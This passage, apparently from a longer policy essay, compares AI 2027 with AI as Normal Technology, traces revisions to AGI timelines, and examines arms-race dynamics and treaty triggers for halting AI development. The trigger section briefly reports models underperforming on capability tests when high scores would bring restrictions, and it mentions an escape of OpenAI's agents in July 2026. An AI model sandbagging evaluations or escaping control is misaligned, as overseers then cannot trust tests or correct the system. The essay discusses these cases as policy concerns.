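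*AI 2027* supports its story with calculations. The team extrapolated the length of software tasks that AI can complete, then estimated when AI would replace human programmers and how much faster research would then go. They also used war games and comments from experts. Eli Lifland, a co-author, discusses these steps in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026).

This kind of forecast is sensitive to the assumed doubling time. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is between eight and nine doublings from half an hour. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every seven months, it will grow from half an hour to a month of work in nearly five years. If it doubles every four months, that will take less than three years. The UN panel puts the current doubling time at four to seven months, so two people who accept the same data can still make forecasts that differ by two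 years.

The same month, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that inventions such as electricity took decades to change the economy because people had to redesign factories, train workers and write rules, and they expect AI to face similar delays. They also expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. On this view, AI's test results are a poor guide to when it will be able to do a whole job.

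The two teams disagree most about AI that improves itself. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Kokotajlo's group predicts that a loop of self-improvement will begin within two to ten years and make present limits irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor think that better design cannot remove the need for slow learning in the real world. Both teams could see the same rise in test scores as evidence that they were right. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, explains why a middle ground is hard to find and notes that it is difficult to understand one worldview while committed to another.

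The title *AI 2027* suggests more confidence than its authors had. All three authors listed below expected AGI later than 2027 when they published it, and they soon moved their dates even later. The table gives each author's median date for "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and more cheaply.

| Author | Median in April 2025 | Median in November 2025 |
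|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2028 | 2030 |
| Thomas Larsen | 2031 | 2033 |
| Eli Lifland | 2031 | 2035 |

The forecast dates then moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) concerns a milestone that precedes AGI, when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. The team's timelines shortened slightly more in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Frequent revision is good forecasting practice, but it would cause problems for a treaty that depended on a date. Governments that had agreed in late 2025 to act two years before AGI would have had to renegotiate within months.

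### Where the rivals agree

In July 2025 members of both teams spent two days at a CSET workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years, and to their surprise they failed to find any. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini then helped them write a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Its eleven points include several predictions:

- AI would probably equal or beat experts on most existing tests within a few years.
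- It might still fail at ordinary errands, such as booking a flight, at the end of 2029.
- Strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029.
- If strong AGI did arrive within a decade, its effects would not be normal at all.

The two teams also agreed that nobody had solved alignment, that AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons, and that developers should face independent audits. Both thought that rapid self-improvement in secret would be dangerous, although only one expected rapid self-improvement.

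This fits the finding from forecasting tournaments that people who disagree about extinction often expect much the same in the near future. It also suggests that rivals can agree on openness before they agree on dates. But the statement does not ask anyone to give up a lead, and its authors say they still disagree "wildly" about the long term.

One of their shared predictions has already failed. They expected AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but by late 2026 it was producing major new results in mathematics. The two teams held opposed theories and still made the same error, so their agreement was not good evidence for the prediction.

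### From a prediction to a plan

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. It describes what the group wants to happen rather than what it expects. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments did not act, but they agree to a slowdown that each can verify, and it arrives in 2040. Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread development over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

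Even this slowdown would transform the economy. Only 8 per cent of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo. A government that expected AI to be a normal technology would find this supposedly cautious path almost as implausible as the race.

Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* calls the plan, at its most basic, an arms control deal. Each country would gain time to make its systems safe without worrying that the other was cutting corners. One reader of the announcement objected that the scenario depends on American leaders adopting the AI safety community's worldview by 2028. The reader thought most politicians treat AI and China as separate problems. This is a serious difficulty because the plan could show two governments how to act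 on a shared forecast but gives them little help in reaching one. According to Lawfare, Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan.

Vice President JD Vance said in a May 2025 interview with the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. In *AI 2027*, racing can end in extinction, but Vance still saw China's behaviour as the main problem. No government is publicly known to have based a decision on either scenario.

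### Do vivid forecasts feed the race?

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, is the main example for people who think forecasts can speed up a race. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", citing growth in computing power, better algorithms and improvements that turn chatbots into agents. He argued that millions of automated researchers could fit a decade of progress into a year. From this he concluded that the United States had to stay ahead of China and that the government would eventually take charge of AGI development.

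That November a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, to develop AGI before anyone else. It is unclear whether Aschenbrenner's essays influenced the commission, since Chinese progress and the success of ChatGPT had already made many people in Washington anxious. But Aschenbrenner told officials in the essays that the prize was close, decisive and within reach. In the models of Armstrong, Emery-Xu and their colleagues, that combination is the most likely to speed up a race. Aschenbrenner also started an investment firm named after the essays, so he stood to profit if he was right about the boom.

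*AI 2027* was written to warn people against racing, but readers can still accept only the parts they find most convincing. Somebody who doubts that AI would turn on its makers, but believes that a few months' lead could be decisive, might finish the story more afraid of China than before.

One argument for such forecasts is that silence would not keep the idea of superintelligence secret. According to the joint statement, major AI companies already claim they will automate AI research and build superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. If independent forecasters said nothing, officials would hear mainly from companies that want investment and agencies that want larger budgets, and would have to guess what rival governments believed. When American officials had to guess how many missiles the Soviet Union had, they imagined a force many times larger than the real one.

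The case for publishing forecasts in general is stronger than the case for publishing them in any particular form. Aschenbrenner gave his readers a date, an enemy and a reason to think they could win. Kokotajlo's group also gave dates, but in both of its scenarios an unrestrained race can end in disaster for the winner, and the second describes a way out. Nobody has tested whether readers respond differently to the two kinds of forecast. An experiment could give officials or students one of these forecasts at random and ask what they would do if a rival slowed down.

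### Agreeing on triggers

Governments that cannot agree on probabilities could agree in advance on what each will do if a particular event occurs. AI companies' safety policies already contain such commitments. A joint version would specify the evidence required, who judges it and how each party must respond.

Suppose two governments are considering a joint halt to larger training runs. Each would lose 10 by halting, and the halt would do good only if AI turned out to be able to copy itself and evade shutdown. One government is worried and puts the chance of that at 70 per cent, while the other is relaxed and puts it at 5 per cent. If AI did turn out to have these abilities, the worried government would value the halt at 30 and the relaxed one at 15.

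| | Worried government | Relaxed government |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain from halting now | 0.7 × 30 − 10 = 11 | 0.05 × 15 − 10 = −9.25 |
| Expected gain from a promise to halt after the finding | 0.7 × (30 − 10) = 14 | 0.05 × (15 − 10) = 0.25 |

The relaxed government refuses to halt now but can accept the promise because it doubts it will ever have to keep it. The two governments need to agree that a halt would be worthwhile if the finding came, but they can disagree about how likely the finding is. If the relaxed government valued the halt at only 8 even after the finding, it would refuse both offers.

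The example also assumes that a halt after the finding would come in time and that both sides would keep their word. A government close to winning would be tempted to dispute the evidence. The AI might also interfere with the test. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models given information that high scores would lead to restrictions scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities. A trigger that relied on one test could therefore fail to go off when it mattered. Events outside the laboratory are harder to hide. Rivals could have named an event like the July 2026 escape of OpenAI's agents as a trigger beforehand, but they had no joint agreement on how to respond.

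A limit on AI also needs an agreed way to end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks what should allow governments to raise a cap on the computing power used to train a model. None of the arms control and environmental treaties Finke surveys includes conditions that would end the whole agreement. Most only set rules for a country that wants to leave.

Finke judges possible treaty conditions mainly by how accurately they track the danger, how easily everyone can verify them and how much freedom they leave each country. The first two often conflict. Everyone can tell when five years have passed, but AI may be no safer by then. A council of experts could judge the danger directly, but governments might weigh unemployment or extinction differently from the council, or be more cautious. Companies would also work hard to meet whatever condition the treaty set, whether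 or not this made AI safer.

A country might need to leave early if a state outside the agreement began to catch up. Finke suggests four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a major AI data centre took about that long. With much longer notice, the outside state could build one and catch up before the members were free to respond.

Finke recommends a fixed period of restraint, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safe development. This would let governments sign an agreement before settling those conditions. But Finke assumes that the signatories already regard AI as about as dangerous as nuclear war seemed in the 1960s. Governments without that belief might never agree to the period of restraint, and any that did agree would still have to decide whose experts ran the organisation.
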